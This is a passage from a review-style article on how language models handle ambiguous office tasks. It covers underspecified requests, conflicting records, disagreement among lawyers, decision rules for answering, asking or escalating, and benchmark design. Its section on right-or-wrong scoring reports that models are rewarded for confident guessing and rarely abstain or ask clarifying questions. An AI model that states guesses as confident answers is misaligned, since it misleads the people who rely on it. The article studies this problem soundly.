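# How reliable language models are on ambiguous workplace tasks that draw on many sources, and how to test it

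## Three kinds of ambiguity and the possible responses to them

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns of language from a very large body of documents and writes text in reply to requests. Companies use these models to answer staff questions, summarise files, draft reports and carry out longer office tasks. An *agent* is a language model that works in steps and can use tools such as search, databases and email. Because a company's archive usually holds far more than a model can read at once, most systems include *retrieval*, a step that selects which documents to give the model before it answers.

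Office questions are often ambiguous. Suppose an employee asks how much notice the company must give its supplier Alder to end "the Alder contract". The master agreement requires 90 days' notice, a later amendment that both sides signed cuts it to 60, and a manager's chat message puts it at 30. The company also has two contracts with Alder, one for software support and one for office cleaning.

The request here is incomplete, the records disagree, and on one point competent lawyers could read all the records and still differ. Using a single label for all three problems can hide the differences between them. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) defines an ill-defined task as one whose goals, constraints or evaluation criteria are underspecified, ambiguous or subjective, so that no fixed standard determines success. This definition covers both a missing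 contract name, which the employee can easily supply, and a legal dispute, which the employee cannot settle.

### The request is incomplete

Suppose the 90, 60 and 30 days all concern the software contract, and the cleaning contract has a notice period of 45 days. A model could read every document in the archive and still be unable to answer correctly, because only the employee knows which contract "the Alder contract" means. This is an *underspecified task*, meaning that its instructions leave out something that changes the right result. An *information gap* is any missing, ambiguous or contradictory item that someone must settle before the task can be done correctly.

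*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), calls such gaps "blockers". Its benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, contains 300 programming and database tasks with 1,131 blockers. Of these, 42% are missing values, 36% are requests with several workable readings, and 22% are instructions that contradict each other. An order to cancel "if spending gets too high" lacks a value, and "the Alder contract" has several readings. An order to end the software contract contradicts itself if it quotes the cleaning contract's reference number.

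*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer distinction between semantic ambiguity, where each reading leads to a different but complete answer, and underspecification, where nobody can do the task without the missing fact. The Alder request doesn't fit neatly into either category, because either contract yields a complete answer but only one answer is useful to the employee. *Referential ambiguity*, a term that *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) includes in its classification of underspecified questions, describes the request better because the words could refer to more than one thing.

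Two studies classify what people leave out of their requests. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that searches the literature and writes long reports. They compared the first and last versions of questions that the researchers had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version added information. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit of scope, such as a period or place, 37% lacked a precise term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. Three academics are a weak basis for estimating percentages in offices, but the categories apply there well enough. Pu and colleagues used 33 tasks in a simulated software company and identified four categories of missing information: the goal (does the employee want a number or a draft letter?), constraints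 (must the contract end by December?), inputs (which version of the file?) and context (which Alder contract does this team deal with?).

An omission matters only if it affects the answer. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea by describing a problem as a set of variables, the rules that connect them, and the values already known. The answer counts as known when it is the same for every combination of values that the rules still allow. For example, if both Alder contracts required 60 days, the model could answer without knowing which one the employee meant.

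A set of unknowns is *sufficient* if learning their values fixes the answer, whatever those values turn out to be. The size *k* of the smallest sufficient set measures how underspecified the problem is. Suppose that the amendment to the software contract takes effect on 1 July, and the employee has not said which contract they mean or when the notice will go out. The answer could be 45, 60 or 90 days, and the model may need both the contract and the date, so *k* = 2. This is the worst case, because if the employee replies "the cleaning one", the model does not need the date.

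Pu and colleagues instead test whether a gap matters by removing a piece of a task and running agents on what remains. They call the gap *outcome-critical* if every run fails, *divergent* if some runs succeed and the end results vary, and *benign* if the agents reliably infer the missing piece. The label therefore depends partly on the models tested, since a gap that is benign for one model may cause another to fail.

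### The records are scattered and disagree

Once the employee has specified the software contract, the request is complete, but the records may still conflict or be insufficient. Retrieval may return the master agreement, the amendment and the chat message, or only some of them. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates a workplace where old records stay on file after a correction, and distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a *cross-source* conflict, different records give different values and the model must find the one that applies. In a *temporal* conflict, the question is about a particular point in the records' history. If the employee asks what notice applied before the amendment, the correct answer is 90 days, so a program that always uses the newest document gets it wrong. The benchmark also tests for insufficient evidence, as when an email mentions an amendment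 that nobody filed.

How a model should handle a conflict depends on why the sources conflict. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, sorted sets of web search results into five categories and attached a response to each. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses the same scheme. Applied to Alder, it works as follows:

- No conflict: one record has "60 days" and another "sixty calendar days". The model should answer directly.
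- Complementary information: the records describe different contracts and are all true. The model should combine them without presenting a debate.
- Outdated information: the amendment has replaced the 90-day term. The model should give priority to the current one.
- Misinformation: someone typed "6 days" into a summary sheet. The model should disregard it.
- Conflicting opinions: two lawyers disagree about the chat message. The model should set out both views neutrally.

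The scheme covers more than conflicts in the records. Cattan and colleagues class underspecified questions under complementary information and give expert disagreement its own category. A model can therefore have every relevant document and still respond badly because it has mistaken one type of conflict for another.

Choosing between sources takes further judgement. *ConflictRAG* (2026) ranks documents that contradict each other on a fact by five criteria: authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents. In the Alder case, these criteria favour different documents. The chat message is more recent, but the signed amendment has more authority. If the archive holds six copies of the master agreement, consistency favours the obsolete figure of 90 days. *ConflictRAG* warns that this criterion can favour an incorrect majority.

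### The evidence is complete and professionals still differ

The chat message has no force if the manager was misremembering the contract. But if the manager sent it to Alder as an offer to accept 30 days from either side, and Alder's representative agreed, a model cannot dismiss it just because it is informal. In *Jaevee Homes Limited v Steve Fincham* (2025), the English High Court found that the parties had made their contract by exchanging WhatsApp messages, according to SCL's *High Court rules that exchange of WhatsApp messages formed a contract* (2025). *WhatsApp messages can be valid contracts* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, further concludes that parties may change an existing contract the same way.

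Many contracts try to prevent this by requiring that any change be written and signed by both sides. English judges have disagreed about whether such a clause works. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rock Advertising Limited (Respondent) v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited (Appellant)* (2018), a tenant behind on its payments for office space had orally agreed a new schedule with the landlord's credit controller. The County Court found that the two had agreed, but held the change invalid because of the clause. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, reasoning that the parties' oral agreement was also an agreement to drop the clause. The Supreme Court sided with the County Court.

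Even then, the judges gave different reasons for the result. Lord Sumption, for the majority, held that parties may bind themselves to a set form for future changes. Lord Briggs thought that parties always remain free to drop the requirement, expressly or by necessary implication, but that these two had not done so. Harris, in the law journal article *Modifications, Wrangles, and Bypassing*, describes the ruling as a break with a near-consensus among common-law countries. All these judges were considering the same clause and conversation, and retrieving another document would not have resolved their disagreement.

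If the Alder contract has such a clause, an English lawyer today would start from 60 days. But an exception called estoppel can stop a party from going back on something the other side relied on. According to the Supreme Court, it requires at least words or conduct that clearly represent the change as valid despite its informality, and something more than the informal promise itself. Two good lawyers could disagree about whether what the company and Alder did in the months after the message meets that test. Both 60 and 30 are then *defensible answers*, meaning that a competent professional could justify either on the evidence, even if others would answer differently.

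The range still has limits. No document or rule supports splitting the difference and answering 45 days, and 90 days is indefensible once the amendment is in force. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) describes similar limits in literary interpretation, where factual accuracy and relevance restrict which readings a critic can defend. Disagreement within these limits need not mean that someone has made a mistake. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) concludes this about experts who assess business proposals, since they can apply different but reasonable standards.

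Sometimes a single word is unclear. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish ambiguity, where a term has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. For example, "serious" is vague in a clause that lets the company leave at once after a "serious" failure by Alder. They use *ambiguity collapse* to describe a model supplying just one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the people who would normally debate it. They accept that a model often has to pick an interpretation to be useful, but harm arises when a confident sentence takes a decision away from the people who should make it.

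### Six possible responses

| Response | What the employee receives | When it suits the Alder question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "60 days", with the amendment as the source | The contract is clear, the amendment is in force and no later message complicates it |
| Answer with a stated assumption | "60 days, assuming you mean software support" | The employee works only with the software team and can easily correct a mistake |
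| Present the alternatives | "45 days for cleaning, 60 for software" | There are few readings and each has a short answer |
| Ask | "Which of the two contracts do you want to end?" | The next step is to draft and send the notice, so the choice must be right |
| Escalate | A note that the legal department now has the question and the documents | The answer turns on whether the chat message changed the contract |
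| Decline | "I cannot establish the notice period; the amendment is missing from the archive" | The evidence is insufficient and nobody available can supply it |

A *clarifying question* goes to the person who set the task, to fill an information gap. *Escalation* means handing a decision to someone with more knowledge or authority. Asking the employee whether the manager's message is binding would be a poor clarifying question, because the employee may well answer but has no authority to decide. Published tests do not always distinguish the two. Trinh and colleagues, for example, use "selective escalation" for asking anyone who has more context or information. *Abstention* means declining to answer or act, and saying so, though some benchmarks also count a clarifying question as abstention. A system could avoid all errors by abstaining every time and doing no work, so evaluators also track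 *coverage*, the share of tasks that a system handles itself instead of passing on. The boundaries between these responses should depend on how burdensome it is to ask and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

A good reply often combines several of these responses. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) describes a parent who asks for help with a child's medication instructions. The clinic's record rules out ibuprofen, while the daycare's form mentions an earlier bad reaction that the parent disputes. The expected reply lays out the claims and their limitations, does not say which medicine to give, helps with safe timing in the meantime, and recommends that the paediatrician and the daycare reconcile their records. A similar reply about Alder would cite the 60 days in the amendment, point out the chat message and refer it to the legal department. It could add that, if the contract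 sets only a minimum, 60 days' notice is long enough on either lawyer's view.

The right response depends on why the model is uncertain. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) distinguishes three cases: gaps in the model's knowledge, which call for looking something up or abstaining; ambiguous input, which calls for a clarifying question; and questions with several acceptable answers, where any one of them will do. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) has a similar scheme but adds randomness in how a model picks its words, which an operator can reduce by changing the settings. A confidence figure alone doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is present, even if the model is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated "50%" could reflect a request that fits two contracts, which the employee can clarify, or an unsettled point of law, which needs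 a lawyer.

Researchers also disagree about which response is correct. For an underspecified question, Cattan and colleagues expect one reply that combines the possible answers, whereas *Why Don't You Know?* counts a request for clarification as correct. A reply that lists the notice periods of both Alder contracts meets Cattan and colleagues' standard, but it is unclear how to classify it under *Why Don't You Know?*.

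### Reliability and the limits of an answer key

A model is reliable on tasks like these if it consistently chooses the right response to the ambiguity as well as the right content. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes a related view from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. It divides reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on how much harm a failure does.

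Their measure of consistent outcomes rewards consistency even when the answer is wrong, so repeating a task is not enough to test reliability. For a task that an agent completes with success rate *p*, the score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that correctly answers "60 days" in eight runs out of ten scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, while one that wrongly answers "90 days" every time has *p* = 0 and scores a perfect 1. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that evaluators should measure the whole course of a task. An agent that reports the right notice period after mistakenly emailing a termination letter to Alder has failed the task.

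An ordinary benchmark records little of this, because it holds one correct answer per task, here "60 days", and awards a point for a match. One model might find both contracts, work out from the employee's earlier emails which one is meant, and check the amendment. Another might open the first Alder file it retrieves and never discover the second. Both would answer "60 days" and get the point, while a third model that sensibly asks which contract the employee means would get nothing. Trinh and colleagues criticize existing tests of programming agents for this problem, since a lucky guess scores the same as a question. The effect can be large. Huang and colleagues report that on one medical benchmark a mid-sized model answered correctly in roughly 60–70% of cases using only the incomplete initial information.

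Allowing repeated attempts can further inflate the score of a model that guesses. Many benchmarks report *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. A model that picks between the two Alder contracts at random has a pass@3 of 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, although it is right all three times in only 12.5% of cases. The employee gets one reply and can't tell whether it came from a successful attempt.

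When professionals disagree, a single answer key fails in a different way, because it treats one expert's answer as the truth. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) graded professional analysts' valuations of the same company against one another and found a median score of 0.33 out of 1.

One remedy is a *rubric*, a list of written criteria for scoring an answer. For Alder, it might require that the answer identify the contract, cite the amendment and mention the chat message. Free-text answers must be read to be scored, and evaluators often use a *model judge*, a language model that grades the output of other models. In an example from *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a memo gives an event's date as 28 October, and a website notice moves it to the 29th. The judge gives 0 to an answer that adopts the 28th without comment and 1 to an answer that reports both dates as a conflict.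 This criterion tests whether a model noticed the discrepancy, but it does not reward concluding that the event is on the 29th, which somebody planning to attend needs to know.

Evaluators can also change the tasks so that guessing no longer earns a good score. Huang and colleagues build families of problems that share the same opening information and differ only in the hidden answer. A model that always assumes the software contract would fail whenever the employee meant the cleaning one. Trinh and colleagues keep a task only if models that cannot ask questions pass it at most 5% of the time. A third design gives a model the same request twice, once with a single Alder contract on file and once with two. *Paired accuracy* is the share of these pairs in which the model acts in the version where it should and holds back in the other. A model that always answers scores zero, as does one that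 always asks.

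## When theory says to answer, ask or hand over

Whether a model should answer, ask a question or hand over an ambiguous task depends on how likely it is to be right and on the downsides of a mistake, a question and a referral. Statisticians and decision theorists worked out rules for making this choice decades before language models existed. The rules are simple and work well for questions with one correct answer. They are harder to apply to ambiguous tasks because they require a probability of being right, which can be hard to estimate or even define.

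### The rule for handing over

Suppose a wrong answer about the notice period costs the company 100, because the termination fails and the company is tied to Alder for longer. Referring the question to the legal department costs 10 in lawyers' time, and a right answer costs nothing. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − *p*), so it is cheaper than a referral only when *p* is above 0.9. The expected cost of answering is 5 when *p* is 0.95 and 20 when *p* is 0.8.

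In general, if a mistake causes a loss of *e* and a referral causes a loss of *r*, the model should answer when *p*, the probability that its answer is correct, is greater than 1 − *r*/*e*. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on recognition systems, and call withholding an answer the *reject option*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system can follow the rule without knowing *p* exactly. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the model should answer whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96.

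The threshold can also vary between questions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of rejecting depends on the case. If the company's contract lawyer is on leave and an outside firm charges 40, the threshold drops to 0.6. The threshold also drops if the lawyers make mistakes. If they are wrong with probability *q*, a referral costs *r* + *q* × *e* on average, and the threshold becomes 1 − *q* − *r*/*e*. For example, if they are wrong 3% of the time and charge 10, the model should answer above 0.87.

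Chow derived the rule for a system that knows the true probabilities. Real systems usually have only estimates, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule did badly when the estimates were far off. Calibration therefore matters here. A model that reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time will pass the 0.9 threshold and answer, at an expected cost of 20 per answer, twice that of a referral.

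### Error rate against coverage

A company that sets one threshold for thousands of questions also needs to know how much work the model will take over and how many mistakes it will make. In the theory of *selective prediction*, a system consists of a predictor, which produces an answer, and a selection function, which accepts or withholds it. Evaluators track coverage, the share of cases accepted, and *risk*, which *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines as the average loss on those cases. If each mistake counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the risk is the error rate among the answers given.

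To plot the error rate against the share of answers accepted, an evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, accepts progressively more of them, and records the error rate of the accepted answers at each step. In an invented example of 1,000 questions, the model answers 400 with 99% accuracy, 300 with 95%, 200 with 80% and 100 with 50%. Each mistake again carries a penalty of 100, and each referral a penalty of 10.

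| Questions the model answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | n/a | 10,000 |
| The 400 surest | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | 6,400 |
| The 700 surest | 70% | 19 | 2.7% | 4,900 |
| The 900 surest | 90% | 59 | 6.6% | 6,900 |
| All | 100% | 109 | 10.9% | 10,900 |

The cheapest policy is to answer the 700 questions on which the model's accuracy exceeds 0.9 and refer the rest. Letting the model answer everything costs more than sending everything to the lawyers. At 90% coverage, the overall error rate is 6.6%, below the 10% that the threshold allows, but the last 200 questions added to reach that coverage bring 40 mistakes. Those mistakes cost 4,000, whereas referring the 200 questions would have cost 2,000. A company should therefore check the accuracy of the least certain answers it accepts as well as the average.

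Often nobody can put a number on the harm from a mistake. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two alternatives to assigning fixed penalties. The company can cap the error rate and let the model answer as many tasks as possible within the cap, or it can set a minimum share of tasks the model must answer (its coverage) and make the error rate as low as possible.

How much the company gains depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If confidence carried no information, the error rate in the example would be about 10.9% at every level of coverage. Evaluators often summarize the curve with a *prediction rejection ratio*, which is 0 for a random ordering of the answers and 1 for an ordering that puts every wrong answer last. The ratio measures only the ordering, so a model whose confidence is always 15 points too high could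 still score 1, even though a company that applied the 0.9 threshold to that confidence would accept too many answers.

### The value of a question

A referral hands over the whole decision, whereas a clarifying question requests one piece of information. Suppose the employee's earlier emails make it 70% likely that they mean the software contract and 30% likely that they mean the cleaning contract. Acting on the wrong contract causes a loss of 100, and interrupting the employee causes a loss of 5. If the model acts on the software contract without asking, the expected loss is 30. If it asks, the employee says which contract they meant, and the loss is 5. When the less likely reading has probability *q*, acting without asking has an expected loss of 100 × *q*, so asking is better when *q* is above 5%.

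The *value of information* from a question is the expected result of the best action after the reply, minus the expected result of the best action now. Subtracting a penalty for asking gives the net value. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this to agents that talk to users. The agent considers the possible replies to each candidate question, asks the question with the highest net value, and stops asking when no question has a positive net value. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and credits Rao and Daumé with using it in 2018 to rank clarifying questions.

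Uncertainty alone is not a reason to ask. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question has no positive information value if the reply would not change the agent's beliefs, its authority or the quality of its later actions. Both Alder contracts in the earlier case require 60 days, so asking which one the employee means gains nothing, but an agent that simply tried to reduce its uncertainty might still ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares these two strategies on ambiguous questions. Its main agent asks only if asking is worth more than acting after a penalty for message length, while a variant looks for the reply that would remove the most uncertainty. The penalty is zero up to a word limit and then rises with each extra word.

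The 5% figure also assumes that the employee answers correctly. If the employee names the wrong contract one time in ten, the expected loss from asking is 5 for the interruption plus 10 for the remaining mistakes. Asking is then worthwhile only if the less likely reading has a probability above 15%.

The burden of asking a question also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that depend on the same person. An agent that searches for a missing fact itself leaves that person free to help with the other tasks, and an agent that asks can keep working while it waits. A model that treats each question in isolation will underestimate the burden of asking many questions in one morning.

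### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Developers select and tune models partly by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks do not deduct points for wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. If a right answer scores 1 point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. A model with a 2% chance of naming the right notice period should still name one to maximize its expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a partly false answer.

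Their remedy is to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence below which the model ought to abstain. The expected score of an answer is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. This is Chow's rule on a different scale. In the Alder example, a right answer saves 10 compared with a referral and a wrong one costs 90 more, which is the same ratio of one to nine.

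Kalai and colleagues also want the prompt to state the threshold, so that a model can adjust to it as students adjust to an exam's marking scheme. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using four leading models of late 2025 and 4,326 factual questions. They added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who wanted a high score would have dropped it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. All four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but still too rarely. Without the safeguard, each scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, worse than the zero it would have scored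 by never answering.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found even less adjustment when it varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, yet the models still answered almost every question. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models listed, but all ten still scored below zero. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. An outside rule can make a model abstain when its stated confidence is too low, but it cannot make up for inflated confidence. Gemini 3 Flash reported 89% confidence on average, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 50 percentage points.

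A model may also abstain more for reasons unrelated to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studied 12 versions of small open models. With the threshold at 0.75, a line telling the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly *less*. Even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare that number with the threshold, they barely responded to the threshold. These models are far weaker than the ones Kalai and colleagues tested, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But an evaluator who changes the wording and the penalty together still cannot tell which one the model responded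 to.

Models can still use their confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained more often when its confidence was lower, although nobody had given it a threshold. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, as if each mistake lost it 3.3 points. A built-in threshold like this would be too low for the Alder question and too high for a question where a wrong answer does no harm.

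Moving the decision outside the model brings a different problem, because calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Moon recalibrated the models' judgements of their own answers on one set of trivia questions and then applied a threshold of 0.75 to another set. This scored worse than giving the models the option to answer "I abstain". A company that calibrates a system on last year's questions could have the same problem with this year's.

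### One confidence figure, several causes

Kalai and colleagues leave ambiguous requests out of their analysis. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Their definition of an error depends only on the question and the answer, so it cannot classify this reply, which is wrong only because of what the user had in mind.

Putting numbers on the losses shows how much the cause of the uncertainty matters. Suppose the model is 70% sure of "60 days" and another search of the archive counts as a loss of 1. The table gives the expected loss for each first step, assuming that if the step doesn't settle the question, the model then takes the lowest-loss step that does.

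| Why the model is only 70% sure | Answer now | Search again | Ask the employee | Refer to legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval missed the amendment | 30 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Two contracts fit the request | 30 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Lawyers differ over the chat message | 30 | 11 | 15 | 10 |

Chow's rule, which compares only answering and referring, would send all three cases to the legal department, but referring has the lowest expected loss only in the last case.

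In practice the model may not report 70% at all. *Why Don't You Know?* tested 16 measures of uncertainty on 539 sets of three matched questions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that lacked a detail needed to answer it. The measures used the probabilities the model assigned to its words, the agreement among repeated answers, the model's stated confidence, or combinations of these. Averaged over five models, the best measure had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.64 on the single-answer questions. Its ratio fell to 0.39 on questions with several acceptable answers, and to 0.43 on a mix of underspecified and single-answer questions. All 16 measures got worse in both cases.

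A model's confidence can be too low when a question has several correct answers and too high when the question is underspecified. If a question has *N* equally good answers and the model knows them all, it may give each a probability of 1/*N*, so a correct answer looks like a guess. On underspecified questions, the models tended to settle on one reading and repeat it, which made them look sure. They asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of those cases, and GPT-4.1 never did, although the prompts did not invite questions. Overconfidence is the more dangerous failure for a company that relies on a confidence threshold. If a model assumes a question is about the software contract and answers "60 days" with 97% confidence, the answer will pass a threshold of 0.9, and an employee who meant the cleaning contract will get the wrong notice period.

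Newer models showed the same pattern in a smaller test, with some improvement. When the evaluators added underspecified questions, the ratio for GPT-5.4's stated confidence fell only from 0.63 to 0.58, whereas GPT-4.1's had fallen from 0.86 to 0.31.

One possible remedy is to look at how a model's answers differ as well as how much. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), a second model reads several answers to the same question and judges whether they disagree because the question is unclear or because the first model lacks knowledge. When the researchers clarified the questions labelled as unclear, the uncertainty dropped sharply, which suggests that the labels were often right. However, the method only works if the answers disagree, so it would miss the ambiguity when a model always assumes that the software contract is meant.

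In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) instead trained a separate program to estimate how ambiguous a question is and used that estimate to adjust the predicted chance of error.

 

A model asked how many levels Pac-Man has could truthfully answer 256, or 21 if it counts only those before the difficulty stops rising. A standard measure based on the spread of answers put the chance of error on this question at 74%, while the adjusted method put it near zero. On one set of ambiguous questions, the adjustment raised the standard measure's prediction rejection ratio from 0.42 to 0.51 for one model. When the researchers combined all their measures, the ratio rose only from 0.56 to 0.57. They also counted an answer as correct if it fitted any listed reading of the question. "45 days" would therefore count as correct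 even for an employee who meant the software contract. The method predicts whether an answer is true on some reading, not whether it is the one the employee needs.

### When several answers are defensible

Clarifying a question does not help when experts disagree on the answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) studied questions that have several valid answers however they are worded, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. They split a model's total uncertainty into two parts. The first is the variation among the valid answers. The second is the difference between the model's distribution of answers and the true distribution, which measures what the model has failed to learn.

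If only one answer is valid, the first part is zero. A model that spreads its answers widely must then be giving the valid one a low probability, so the spread is a useful warning. When several answers are valid, a wide spread doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong. Suppose a model answers "60 days" in six runs out of ten and "30 days" in the other four. If lawyers divide in the same proportion, the model matches professional opinion, but if every lawyer would answer "30 days", it is wrong in six runs out of ten. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation based on the model's answers alone can distinguish these two cases.

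Their experiments fit the proof. They scored each measure by how often it correctly picked which of two questions the model understood less well, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing the answers of three different models scored 0.85 to 0.87 on single-answer questions, but only 0.50 to 0.51 on one set of questions with several valid answers and 0.58 to 0.60 on another. They took the true spread of answers from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the subject of the question. That is reasonable for trivia but a poor guide to which answers a doctor or lawyer would defend, so the proof is more likely than the scores to hold for office work.

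The phrase "probability of being correct" then has several possible meanings. For "60 days" in the dispute over the chat message, it could be:

- the chance that a competent lawyer could justify the answer, which is close to 1;
- the share of lawyers who would give it, perhaps 0.7;
- the chance that a court would uphold it, perhaps 0.8;
- the chance that it matches the one lawyer who wrote the answer key.

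Under the first meaning, "30 days" also has a probability close to 1. The two figures add up to almost 2, so they cannot be the probabilities of competing answers. With a threshold of 0.9, the model should answer under the first meaning and refer the question under the second or third. Better calibration would not resolve this, because someone must decide which answers count as correct before calibration can be checked.

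The rules still apply if each probability refers to a definite event. Chow's rule can use the chance that an answer falls outside the defensible range, provided that several professionals have set that range. The value of a question can be calculated from the chance that the model has misread the request. Choosing between two defensible answers is partly a matter of authority, so a confidence threshold is not enough to determine whether the model should choose. The condition in *Proactive Service Agents* allows for this, because a reply can be valuable for changing what an agent is authorised to do. The legal department may be no surer than the model about the chat message, but its decision can still be worth the cost of 10 because the company has given it the power to decide.

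## Experiments that remove information from a task

An experimenter can test whether a model notices missing information by taking a task the model normally completes, removing a fact the result depends on, and giving the model a way to ask for it. For example, "draft the notice to end our software support contract with Alder" becomes "draft the notice to end the Alder contract". Because the experimenter chose what to remove, they know the right result and what the model should ask to reach it.

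Most of these experiments compare three conditions. In the first, the model has the full instructions. In the second, a needed fact is removed and the model cannot ask about it. In the third, the same fact is removed, but the model can question a simulated user, usually another language model that has the full instructions. The drop in performance from the first condition to the second shows how much the missing fact matters, and the third shows how much of that loss the model recovers by asking. Any remaining loss comes from questions the model did not ask or asked badly, or from replies it failed to use.

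### Early versions

QuestBench (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) used the simplest form of this design. As Pu and colleagues describe it, each reasoning problem lacks exactly one value, and the benchmark tests whether the model asks for that value. An office request, by contrast, may lack several facts or none.

*AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to longer tasks. It used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. An agent must fix each bug, and automatic tests check the fix. OpenAI's GPT-4o cut each report down to a vague summary. It also played the user, answering only from the full report and otherwise replying that it did not have the information. When the instructions required the models to ask questions, all six fixed significantly more bugs than they did from the summary alone, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80% of its performance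 with the full reports, but the newer Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 61%.

Without that requirement, the models rarely asked questions. In a second experiment, each model received either a full report or a summary, with instructions that encouraged questions weakly or strongly. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Sonnet 4 failed to ask any for 44% of the summaries. When they described questions as critical to success, it failed to ask for 18% of the summaries and asked unnecessarily for 3% of the full reports. Under the same strong wording, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions for 93% of the full reports, so it hardly distinguished them from summaries. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under either wording.

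Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that GPT-4o's summaries contained fewer error messages and less code than vague bug reports written by real users, so the summaries should have been easy to recognise as incomplete. They also counted only the questions that a model asked in its first three turns. This works for gaps that are visible at the start, but many gaps in office work appear later, for example when someone opens a second file.

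### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

Trinh and colleagues removed information that an agent would notice was missing only after starting the task. Their annotators altered 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks so that each contained three to five gaps. One request is for the number of "quick pit stops", without a definition of "quick". The agent can discover that the definition is missing only by searching the database and the company's business rules and finding no threshold in either.

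To test whether this exploration mattered, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and a way to ask questions, but no access to the database or the business rules. The share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The share fell least for contradictions, because both conflicting statements are often in the request itself. A system that checks only the wording of an employee's request before work begins would miss most gaps of this kind.

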